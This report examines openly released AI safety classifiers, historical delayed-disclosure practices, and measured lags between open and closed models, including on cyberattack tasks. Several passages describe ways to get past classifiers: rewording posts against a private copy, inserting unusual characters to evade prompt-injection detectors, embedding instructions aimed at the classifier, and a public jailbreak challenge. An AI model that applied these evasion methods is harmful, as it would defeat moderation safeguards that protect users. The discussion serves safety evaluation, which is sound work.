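Meta's Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from 2025, labels text or images "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category of harm. Its fixed list has 14 categories, ranging from violent crime to election misinformation. Meta made the model from the open Llama 4 Scout by removing the sixteen routed experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, keeping the shared expert, and fine-tuning the resulting model.

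Meta's classifier Llama Guard 4 12B caught 69% of unsafe English replies and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones, according to its model card. At those rates, a service with 100 unsafe replies in every 10,000 would catch 69 of them and also flag 1,089 safe ones. Only about 6% of the flagged replies would be unsafe, so blocking them all would annoy many users. Recall fell to 43% across seven other languages and 41% for prompts with a single image.

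Google's ShieldGemma 2, a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, checks only images, while the older ShieldGemma 1 handles text. Like gpt-oss-safeguard, ShieldGemma 2 takes a written policy, but it doesn't reason before answering. It gives the probability that the answer to "Does the image violate the above policy?" is yes, and the operator sets the threshold for blocking an image. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* gives F1 scores of 88.6% for sexually explicit images, 93.7% for dangerous content and 85.0% for violence, compared with 80.3%, 91.0% and 57.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Google generated the test images itself, about 500 for each policy. It warns that ShieldGemma 2 is highly sensitive to the policy's wording.

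The developers' own figures aren't comparable because each company used different data and rules. Mistral tested many of the classifiers side by side in a paper on Shieldstral, its own 3-billion-parameter model. On the combined text benchmarks, The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports F1 scores of 84.9% for both Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, 69.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 54.7% for ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter text model. Classifiers with fixed categories are at some disadvantage in these tests, because a test may define harm differently from the categories they learned.

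In Mistral's test of unfamiliar rules, the OpenAI model scored 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. The result is more persuasive because it went against Mistral's interest.

### Speech, medicine and privacy

OpenAI published Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in 2022. It trained the first version on 680,000 hours of audio. OpenAI still lists Whisper among its open models on Hugging Face but has kept some newer transcription models closed, including gpt-4o-transcribe from 2025.

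Google's MedGemma, also from 2025, is a version of Gemma 3 trained further on medical text and images such as X-rays. A hospital can adapt it and run it on its own machines. The case for openness is even stronger for privacy filters, which find names, addresses or account numbers in text so that an operator can remove them. If a company had to send its customers' records to an outside service for filtering, it would be sharing the details it wanted to protect.

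### Narrow in purpose, general in ability

Whisper has narrow abilities because it was trained on recordings and their transcripts, so it would be of almost no use as a starting point for a chemistry assistant. But gpt-oss-safeguard is narrow mainly in its intended use, and anyone can use it as a chatbot against OpenAI's advice. On a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, the larger version averaged 80.9% at the highest reasoning setting, compared with 81.3% for gpt-oss-120b.

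OpenAI recognised this and did not rely on the classifiers' narrow purpose to argue that they were safe to release. It tested them as chatbots, and they did about as well as the gpt-oss models they were fine-tuned from, though somewhat worse on several kinds of harmful request. For worst-case risks, it reasoned that its earlier study of gpt-oss still applied because the fine-tuning had added no biological or cybersecurity data. People could also already download gpt-oss, so a fine-tuned copy with roughly the same abilities added very little risk.

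This reasoning holds only if the parent model is open and the new training data avoids dangerous subjects. Google could not use it in the same form for MedGemma, which is designed to have more medical knowledge than Gemma. Reading an X-ray has little to do with making a pathogen, so this added knowledge doesn't make MedGemma dangerous, but tests of Gemma 3 alone can't establish that it is safe.

The argument would fail if a company turned its closed flagship into a classifier and published the result. The classifier would retain most of what the flagship had learned, and further training could probably restore much of the general behaviour. It is safer to train a small model from scratch, or to start from one that is already public, as OpenAI and Google did.

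Truly narrow abilities rule out many kinds of misuse, but a developer still has to consider the harm a tool can do within its field. For example, a police state can use a speech recogniser to transcribe intercepted calls in bulk, and a thief can use a privacy filter to find account numbers in stolen files.

### Learning where a classifier fails

Someone who wants to get a forbidden post past an open classifier can run a private copy and reword the post until the label changes. The service receives only the final version, whereas a hosted classifier would also record the failed attempts.

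In an independent 2025 evaluation, Hackett and colleagues, from Lancaster University and the AI security company Mindgard, attacked six systems that detect malicious prompts, including Meta's open Prompt Guard and Microsoft's closed Azure Prompt Shield. They inserted unusual characters or substituted words while preserving the prompt's meaning, and some of the methods evaded detection in up to 100% of attempts. Using open models to work out which words mattered most to a classifier made their attacks on closed systems more successful. Publishing a detector can therefore weaken other companies' detectors. OpenAI faces a similar risk because gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner use the same approach and may share weaknesses.

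A private policy gives gpt-oss-safeguard some protection that Llama Guard lacks. An attacker who downloads Llama Guard 4 has the complete set of categories, but one who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard still has to guess how the chess forum worded its rules. That protection disappears if the forum uses a public policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies, which save small developers a lot of work but also show an attacker what to test against.

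An attacker can also write a post that contains instructions to the classifier. OpenAI ran a related test in which a user message tried to make the model say "access granted" against the system message's orders. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for gpt-oss-20b, and the larger one resisted 73% of the time, compared with 78% for its base model. OpenAI considers this less important because it doesn't recommend the models for direct conversation with users. But a moderation system puts a stranger's post in the user message, where the test placed its attack. OpenAI hasn't shown how often such a post would change a policy label, and an operator would do well to test this before relying on the model.

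### Publishing tests and tools without weights

In November 2026, however, OpenAI kept the weights of a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that vetted organisations can use it free through OpenAI's API. In early internal tests it cut the number of images people had to review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones as the existing system. OpenAI won't give it to individual developers who lack training in reviewing such material, according to UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*. Keeping the weights also prevents offenders from testing images against a private copy, though the reports don't give this as OpenAI's reason.

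OpenAI published a model card with evaluation results, which is rare for such tools. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, argue that this gives safety teams the information they need to use the classifier well and improve on it. Two of the paper's five authors, Camille François and Juliet Shen, have held senior roles at ROOST, which helped develop the tool, so they are not entirely disinterested. Their argument is still sound, because a team that knows a classifier's error rates can decide how many reviewers to hire and where to set the threshold, even without access to the weights.

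Anthropic publishes tools for testing models but no Claude weights. The main example is Petri, which it released as open-source code in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and Petri has one AI model play the user and simulate any tools while it probes the model under test. Another model then reads the conversations and scores them for behaviour such as deception. Petri contains no language model, so the only new capability an attacker could gain by downloading it is the testing method. The researcher has to supply the models, which may mean paying Anthropic or a competitor for access.

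Anthropic has also let outsiders test a classifier without giving them its weights. In February 2025 it put a version of Claude online behind its Constitutional Classifiers, which block questions about topics such as chemical weapons, and invited the public to try to get past them. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels of the test. Anthropic could study every attempt and fix the system before using it more widely.

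### Who would otherwise go without

Open release allows testing that Anthropic's public trial did not. Researchers can download a classifier, measure it on languages or dialects that its developer ignored, publish the results without permission, and retrain it to fix the flaws they find. Llama Guard 4 caught only 43% of unsafe replies in languages other than English, so a service in Thailand or Portugal has good reason to want a classifier it can test and retrain.

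Small services benefit in a more basic way, because many can't afford to collect and label thousands of examples. They could use a free hosted classifier, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, but they would have to send users' posts to another company and accept its categories, and the company could change or withdraw the service. Nobody can withdraw an openly released model, which makes a dangerous model hard to deal with but helps a forum that depends on a safety tool. *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, a statement from the launch of gpt-oss-safeguard, describes this permanence as an advantage of that model.

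These tools help only if people use them. Hugging Face showed about 155,000 downloads of Llama Guard 4 in one month and about 5,600 of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard in another, though downloads don't measure how many services run the models. A volunteer forum may lack the hardware to run a reasoning model on every post, but it could run the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard only on posts that members report, where a few seconds' delay hardly matters.

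I think publishing the classifier is usually the better choice for ordinary moderation. Most people who post insults or spam won't download it to test their wording, and an imperfect filter is better for a forum than none. The case for publishing is weaker for a filter that guards against biological weapons, because a few determined attackers matter more and the companies running the strongest models can build their own filters.

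## Delayed disclosure in software, patents and defence

Software companies, patent offices and governments released material after a delay long before AI developers did. Many use a fixed period, such as two years for some program code or 25 years for most classified government records. A fixed period works when the reason for holding something back fades with time, as commercial value usually does. Governments treat weapons information differently because a design that worked forty years ago still works.

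### Old game code and new cheats

The American games studio id Software published the source code of its shooter Doom in December 1997, four years after the game went on sale. Source code is the readable text of a program, which other programmers need to change it. The studio released Quake's code in December 1999, three and a half years after that game's launch in June 1996. It kept its rights in the maps, pictures and sounds, so people still had to buy the games to play them in their original form.

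id waited until it had earned most of what it could from each game. But plenty of people still played Quake online in 1999, and some of them used the code to cheat. In an online shooter, each player runs a program called a client, which draws the scene and sends the player's moves to a shared server. With the source code, a player could build a client that aimed automatically or revealed opponents the normal program kept hidden.

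Four days after the release, id's lead programmer, Carmack (1999), acknowledged that people were upset and predicted "a sorting out period". He proposed, in remarks reproduced in Shacknews' *Carmack on Q1 Cheating*, that servers admit only players running an approved version of the client. He also pointed out that whoever ran a server had always been able to rig the game, for instance by reducing the damage they took.

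Two months later, a player commenting on Slashdot's *John Carmack Enforcing the GPL on Quake Source* (2000) complained that the release had almost destroyed the Quake community. The same player said most popular servers banned cheats immediately, so the damage was probably uneven. In *The Case of the Quake Cheats*, Raymond took the episode seriously despite the low stakes because he thought the countermeasures could serve as a laboratory model for more important systems.

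When id released Quake II's source code in December 2001, four years after the game's launch, Carmack answered the same complaint in advance by saying that plenty of cheats already existed, according to Shacknews' *quake2 source code*. AI developers now make the same kind of marginal-risk argument, with the same weakness. Existing cheats show that the game was already insecure, but not how many more people would cheat once they had the code.

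With Quake III, id waited longer, releasing the code in August 2005, more than five and a half years after the game. Even then, bit-tech reported that players were still competing in it for large prizes. The harm from releasing the code depended on how many people still relied on the old game, which id's sales figures did not measure well.

### Licences with a date written in

Studios that open old games rarely commit to a schedule, so *Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024) does not treat the practice as a core example. Its subject is software that a company sells under restrictive terms and plans from the start to open later. Schoen, Vasile and Fogel wrote the study for the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

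The best-known way to make such a commitment is the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced in 2016. A company using it publishes its source code immediately, and anyone may read, change and test the program, but by default they may not use it for real work ("production use"). The company also names an open licence and a "Change Date" on which that licence automatically takes effect, at most four years after each version is published.

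Suppose a company publishes version 1 of a database in March 2024 and version 2 in March 2025, and restricts each for four years. Version 1 becomes open in March 2028 and version 2 in March 2029. As long as the company keeps releasing new versions, its newest code stays restricted while older versions become open.

Schoen and colleagues list sixteen well-known projects that had adopted the licence. Eight of them open each version four years after its release, another four do so after three years, and one, ArcticDB, does so after two. DragonflyDB announced a five-year delay, which the cap should reduce to four.

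Many adopters relax the ban on production use and forbid only services that compete with their own. Sentry, which sells software for tracking errors, complained that every company worded this exception differently, so customers had to study each licence. In November 2023 it published the Functional Source License, which has fixed wording and a shorter wait. For two years anyone may use the code except to compete with its developer, after which it moves to the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence. Sentry's *Now's the Time for Delayed Open Source* acknowledges that the company paid for the Open Source Initiative's study. The study nevertheless questions why companies need a delay at all when a stricter open licence might serve them as well.

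The makers of Ghostscript, a program that interprets print files, were early users of delayed release. From about 1998, they released each version under an open licence once it was roughly a year old. In 2006 they dropped the delay and offered customers a choice between an open licence and a paid one. They had decided that the delay made little difference to sales, because customers were paying to avoid the conditions of the open licence.

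Schoen and colleagues also found that companies now usually tie the open release to a date rather than an event. Some early projects opened the previous version whenever a new one shipped, as xAI first promised to do with Grok, but this practice has become much less common. Companies that set a condition, such as finding funding first, do not always make the release.

These licences delay permission to compete, but the code is public from the first day, when anyone looking for security flaws can read it. A later change in the licence therefore makes hardly any old code more harmful. An AI company that copied these licences exactly would publish its weights at launch and restrict their commercial use for two years. That might protect its income, but it would not stop a criminal from running the model.

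### Patents and secrecy orders

Patents also let competitors read how an invention works long before they may freely copy it. The inventor describes the invention publicly and in return gets the right to stop others from using it for a limited time. American law requires enough detail for a skilled person to make and use the invention. Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, and a patent normally expires 20 years after filing.

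The 18 months before a patent application is published give the applicant time to file in other countries and to withdraw if the application looks likely to fail. The patent itself expires later, to give the inventor time to profit. Neither period is based on how dangerous the invention is, and 18 months would be far too short for a new weapon to become obsolete. The United States handles dangerous inventions separately, through secrecy orders.

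The US government first imposed secrecy orders on inventions during the First World War and revived them in the Second. Congress made them permanent with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, shortly before a peace treaty with Japan would have ended the wartime orders and released the inventions they covered. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes the procedure. Patent Office staff screen every application against a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to the relevant agency, such as the Navy or the Department of Energy. If the agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue an order. The inventor must then keep the invention secret or risk a fine, prison or loss of the patent.

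In peacetime the government must renew each secrecy order every year, but it can do so indefinitely. The Patent Office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent while an order is in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). *Invention Secrecy Activity*, the Federation of American Scientists' table of Patent Office figures, shows that agencies seldom lift these orders.

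| Fiscal year, ending 30 September | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

Even in 2024, the busiest of these years, agencies lifted fewer than one in 150 of the orders in force at the start of the year. At that pace they would need about 160 years to lift all the current orders. Most orders cover work by the government or its contractors. Private inventors received about 15 a year on average over the period, and none in 2024.

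There is little public evidence on whether inventions released from secrecy have done any harm, partly because agencies release so few. Nestor reports that the inventions now public range from warhead production to paint, so weapons work is sometimes released. But an official must first approve the release, and there is no deadline for deciding.

This caution has drawbacks. The 1971 screening list included inflatable boats and solar generators alongside chemical weapons, and the government has blacked out nearly all of the more recent lists, so inventors can't tell what might lead to an order. They can ask for compensation, but a 1980 congressional report found that this right was "more illusory than real". An agency that reviews thousands of orders a year also has little reason to lift one, since it would be blamed if the invention turned out to be dangerous.

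Nestor also argues that the orders have become less effective. A 2013 change to American patent law gave inventors more freedom to reveal an invention before applying for a patent. If an inventor has already done so, an order can only stop them from revealing more.

### Records that open after 25 years

In the United States, Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, by default declassifies records of permanent historical value at the end of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anybody has reviewed them. A classified memo from March 1995, for example, would have been declassified on 31 December 2020. The rule is based on the assumption that the reasons for secrecy have gone by then, because over 25 years war plans lapse, negotiations end and most equipment goes out of service.

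Officials can keep a record closed if one of those reasons still applies. The order, which the Information Security Oversight Office publishes, lists nine grounds, and several depend on present circumstances. For instance, an agency can withhold a war plan that is still in effect, or details that would weaken a current weapon system. But the ground for weapons of mass destruction covers any information that would help someone develop, produce or use them, even if it concerns an American weapon that left service decades ago.

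Exempt records usually open after 50 years, but the order allows "key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction" to stay secret for 75. A 1980 report on making a chemical weapon could therefore remain closed until the end of 2030, or until the end of 2055 if it contained key design concepts. To keep it secret beyond 75 years, an agency would need the approval of an interagency panel and would have to name a later date or an event that would end the secrecy. The White House's *21st Century Government* presented the order as the first to establish that no record may stay classified indefinitely.

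The schedule has been less automatic in practice. President Clinton introduced the 25-year rule in 1995, and David's *Can We Finally See Those Records?* describes how later orders postponed its deadlines and added exemptions. Officials who know what a file contains can nearly always find a reason to delay its release, and relatively few high-level records had come out by the time David wrote.

Nuclear weapons information is exempt from the timetable. The Atomic Energy Act calls it Restricted Data, a category that covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of their fuel and the use of that fuel to generate energy. This information is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it. However old it is, it stays secret until the Department of Energy decides that publishing it would pose no undue risk.

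In November 2006, the American government took down a large online archive of captured Iraqi documents, some of them from the country's nuclear research before the 1991 Gulf War. Weapons experts had warned that some of the papers went beyond public information about building a bomb. Nobody has shown that a foreign government used them. The papers still worried the experts after fifteen years because they were considering what the papers added to other public sources, not their age.

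### Export limits on fast computers

The United States has also relaxed controls because other suppliers caught up. For decades it restricted exports of fast computers, which help design nuclear weapons and break codes. Companies needed a licence to sell machines above a certain speed to countries such as Russia or China. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and kept raising the limit.

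The limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. By January 2002 it had reached 85,000, and President Bush then announced an increase to 190,000. This was an almost sevenfold increase in 17 months, doubling about every six months, far faster than individual processors were improving.

Officials were responding to what buyers could get elsewhere. IT World Canada reported that the administration expected machines with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to become widely available in early 2002, and concluded that other countries would sell them if American companies did not. Limiting the speed of each machine also did little to stop buyers who could link many slower ones into a cluster, which the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts as a high-performance computer alongside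 the traditional supercomputer.

GAO repeatedly faulted the reasoning behind the increases, though it did not dispute that computers were spreading. Its *Export Controls* (1998) found that the government had loosened the rules in 1996 before establishing how countries of concern could use the machines for military purposes. The Department of Energy did not finish its study of the machines' use in nuclear weapons development until June 1998. GAO also found two significant limitations in a Stanford University study of foreign availability, which had been a key element in the 1996 decision. Companies had meanwhile exported machines without licences, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

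Under a law Congress passed in 1998, a president who wanted to raise the export limit on computer speed had to report on the military uses of computers at the new speed and their implications for national security, as well as on foreign availability. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) observed that the report justifying the increase to 190,000 MTOPS focused on availability, and GAO called for a more thorough analysis. When the government adopted a new measure of speed in 2006, GAO again found that the justification did not fully meet the law's requirements.

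The wide availability of fast computers was a good reason to stop restricting American exporters, since a control that buyers can easily avoid achieves little. But it did much less to show that the computers were harmless, because a machine fast enough to simulate a warhead in 1996 could still do so in 2002, when that speed was ordinary.

### Rules based on age and rules based on content

| Material | When it becomes available | Reason for waiting | Harm from old material |
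|---|---|---|---|
| Quake source code | When the owner chose, after 3.5 years | Sales of the game | Cheating in a game people still played |
| Code under the Business Source or Functional Source License | Readable at once, open within 2 to 4 years | Competition | Very little, as it was never secret |
| Patents | Readable after 18 months, free to use after 20 years | Filing abroad, then profit | Separate screening for danger |
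| Inventions under secrecy orders | When an agency agrees | National security | Little public evidence |
| Most classified records | After 25 years | Sources, plans and equipment still in use | Exemptions for known risks |
| Designs of chemical and biological weapons | After up to 75 years, or later with approval | The designs still work | Withheld because of this risk |
| Restricted Data | When the Department of Energy agrees | The designs still work | Withheld because of this risk |
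| Fast computers | When the speed limit rises | Similar machines not yet common abroad | Military uses poorly assessed |

People use a fixed period when they are protecting material that loses value as it ages. A competitor gains less from a four-year-old database than from a new one, and a cancelled war plan mainly interests historians. Because the material also becomes less useful to anyone who might misuse it, one date can apply to all of it.

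Weapons information loses value only for those who already have something better. The United States stopped using its first atomic bomb designs long ago because it had stronger ones. A country with no bomb would still find them useful and might even prefer them, since an early design can be simpler to build. Old material is therefore most dangerous in the hands of those far behind, and a developer who judges it against the latest version will tend to underrate the danger.

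Like the weapons rules, an absolute capability threshold for AI models depends on what a model can do, not on its age. A developer that uses one would probably keep some harmless models closed for years, as the Patent Office has surely done with some harmless inventions, and outsiders would find it hard to challenge a decision based on secret tests. A yearly review doesn't solve this if the reviewers rarely approve a release.

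### Where model weights differ

A developer can't reliably remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model the way an archivist can black out a paragraph about a nerve agent and release the rest of the file. The model's knowledge of chemistry is spread across the same weights it uses to write a letter or fix a program. The closest equivalent is to leave material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the developer has to do that before training. Afterwards, it usually has to release the whole model or none of it.

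People can also improve weights after release, whereas a 1960 document will contain the same information in 2060, although its readers may have better equipment. Game code is more like weights in this respect, because programmers have kept improving Doom and Quake for decades. The cheats were also modifications, written by people outside id. Export officials faced a similar problem with computer clusters, because they had to consider what a buyer could build from permitted parts as well as what each part could do.

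The biggest difference is speed. When id released Quake's source code, it had just launched Quake III, so the code was two generations old. Grok 2 fell two generations behind in a year, and Meta's ten-week delay with Muse Spark 1.2 was much shorter than any of the delays used for software licences or patents. Releasing new models more often makes a company's old ones obsolete sooner, but it does not help hospitals replace vulnerable computers any faster.

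The cheating in Quake was also easier to contain than misuse of a model would be. A cheater had to connect to somebody else's server, whose operator could check the client and refuse entry, whereas a person can run a downloaded model on a private machine without connecting to anyone.

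## How far open models trail closed ones

By most estimates from 2026, the best open models perform about as well as the best closed models did four months earlier. Some tests show a lag of seven or eight months, especially tests that are hard and that developers could not see in advance. The lag shrank a great deal in 2024 but has not clearly shrunk since.

### Turning a score into a lag

To measure a lag in months, a researcher takes an open model's score on some test and finds out when a closed model first scored at least as high. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives a simple formula:

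gap = D − T

The gap is the time between an open model's release and the earliest date on which any closed model had reached its score. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the first closed model to reach that level, 3.4 months earlier.

After an open model is released, its lag behind closed models keeps growing until a better open model arrives. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports figures from the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who tracks models on one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index because the company keeps changing its tests. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December 2026 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. If none appeared in the first 90 days after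 the release, the lag would average 109 days over that period. An estimate based only on release days is therefore lower than one that counts every day.

Epoch AI found that the best open model trailed the best available model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, it took the open model with the highest score so far and found the last date on which the best available model was not significantly better than it. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

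That rule is lenient because an open model can lose 19 of 20 comparisons and still count as level. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

### Why points and months can disagree

The highest ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so a four-month lag should equal about 5 points. But Epoch found that open models were 8 points behind on average (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), which is more than six months of progress at that rate. The lenient rule probably explains most of the mismatch, because the six-month lag under the stricter rule would equal about 7.5 points.

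The gap in points and the lag in months also respond differently to a new closed model. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with an ECI score of 151.6, between GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 that November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind, and 6.1 points below the leading closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap grew to 7.8 points, while the lag grew by only three days.

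A lag in months shows how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open models, but it is a poor measure of how much better the newest closed models have become. If a closed developer makes a large advance, the gap in points widens immediately, but the lag grows only as time passes without an open model catching up.

### Estimates of the overall lag

Epoch AI now estimates a lag of four months. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

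Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got a similar result from different data in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The report uses METR's measurements of task length, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla estimates that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. It calculates that closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling. The best closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as long as the best open models can.

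Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described Mozilla's report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch's estimate is close to Mozilla's, which makes Mozilla's more credible. But these comparisons use the largest open models, which few people can run themselves. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index.

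Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said in its autumn 2026 report that they trail closed ones by two to five months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news feed. The British government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on other organisations' data. Bengio and colleagues gave a more cautious estimate of less than one year in the International AI Safety Report.

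The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed closed models by about eight months in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

| Source | Period or model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
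| Mozilla | Data to September 2026 | METR task lengths | 4.4 months |
| HeadTopics, on Raschka's figures | May 2024 to December 2026 | Fixed index, on release day | 2 to 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Public and private benchmarks | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Public and private benchmarks | 6 months |

The gap varies widely between tasks, which an overall figure doesn't show. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3, an open model, debuted at the top of a ranking for website code. But on professional work graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of K3, which means graders should prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41% at finding several facts in a million-token text, compared with 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture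 assembly.

### Public benchmarks, hidden models and distillation

Developers choose which results to publish, which can make the lag look much shorter. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them.

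CAISI also combined the results into a single score, on a scale where an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

One likely cause is that open developers tune their models to public benchmarks. Epoch warns that this may make its estimate of the gap too low. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public mathematics test, they scored 97% and 100%, respectively.

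But tuning cannot explain everything. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored an estimated 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. That gap is as wide as the one on PortBench, even though the challenges are public. Many older public tests are now too easy to separate strong models, so including them in an average makes the models look more alike.

Epoch's estimate may also be too low because closed developers sometimes keep their strongest models unreleased. If a company uses a model internally for three months before launch, its lead is three months longer than the public dates suggest. Open developers hold models back too, though often for less time. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service 12 days before publishing the weights, so Raschka's 64-day lag would have been 52 days if he had counted to the hosted launch.

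Distillation makes the lag harder to interpret, because none of the estimates separates its effect from that of the open developers' own research. If distillation has helped open developers keep up, the lag could grow when closed developers restrict access or get better at blocking bulk copying. Distillation can copy what a closed model's answers contain, but it may not pass on the skills needed for a long task with many decisions. The Decoder suggests this may be why Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at building cyberattacks.

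Some testing choices make open models look further behind than they are in practice. CAISI tested leading closed models with their outer safeguards switched off to find out the most they could do. Ordinary customers get versions that block some requests, so the gap may be smaller than measured for someone who wants help with a blocked request.

### Cyberattacks

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models and put the lag at four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

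AISI first used 70 short tasks, including finding flaws in software, taking programs apart and breaking codes. Eighteen were suitable for someone with technical training but little knowledge of cybersecurity, and eight would normally require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

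AISI then tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack without human help. Attacking one simulated company network, called "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyberattacks even at release. This puts DeepSeek's lag on this test at more than seven months, so AISI's headline range describes GLM-5.2 better than it describes DeepSeek.

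AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The tests also lack active defenders, and they can't show whether a model got stuck because it didn't know how to hack the next machine or because it lost track of a long task. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities.

The same computing budget can also cost far more with one model than with another. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised rates. An attacker could therefore buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts could make up for part of DeepSeek's lag, but only if the model sometimes gets past the difficult step.

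CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show that an open model can be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. CAISI judged the model's cyber skills to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the possible goals. Claude Mythos Preview, which was only two months older, achieved 57%. AISI warns that its own estimate does not predict how quickly open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

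On 16 October 2026, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3, the leading open model, trailed closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, slightly longer than AISI's earlier estimate. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean the lag had grown since July.

### No equivalent for biology

AISI says its results support no inferences about abilities other than cybersecurity. No one seems to have published an estimate of how many months open models trail closed ones in biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it recorded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, so wrong instructions would score the same as equally detailed correct ones.

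OpenAI's study of gpt-oss gives a minimum lag for one skill, finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures. The retrained gpt-oss-120b did worse than o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025, so it was more than three and a half months behind on that test when it came out in August. In Meta's tests, an open model did better than Muse Spark on biological threats, but outsiders cannot calculate a lag from this result because Meta did not name the open model.

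To properly estimate how far open models trail closed ones in biology, someone would need to run the same private tests on a series of both kinds of model with known release dates, as AISI did for cyberattacks.

### Whether the gap is closing

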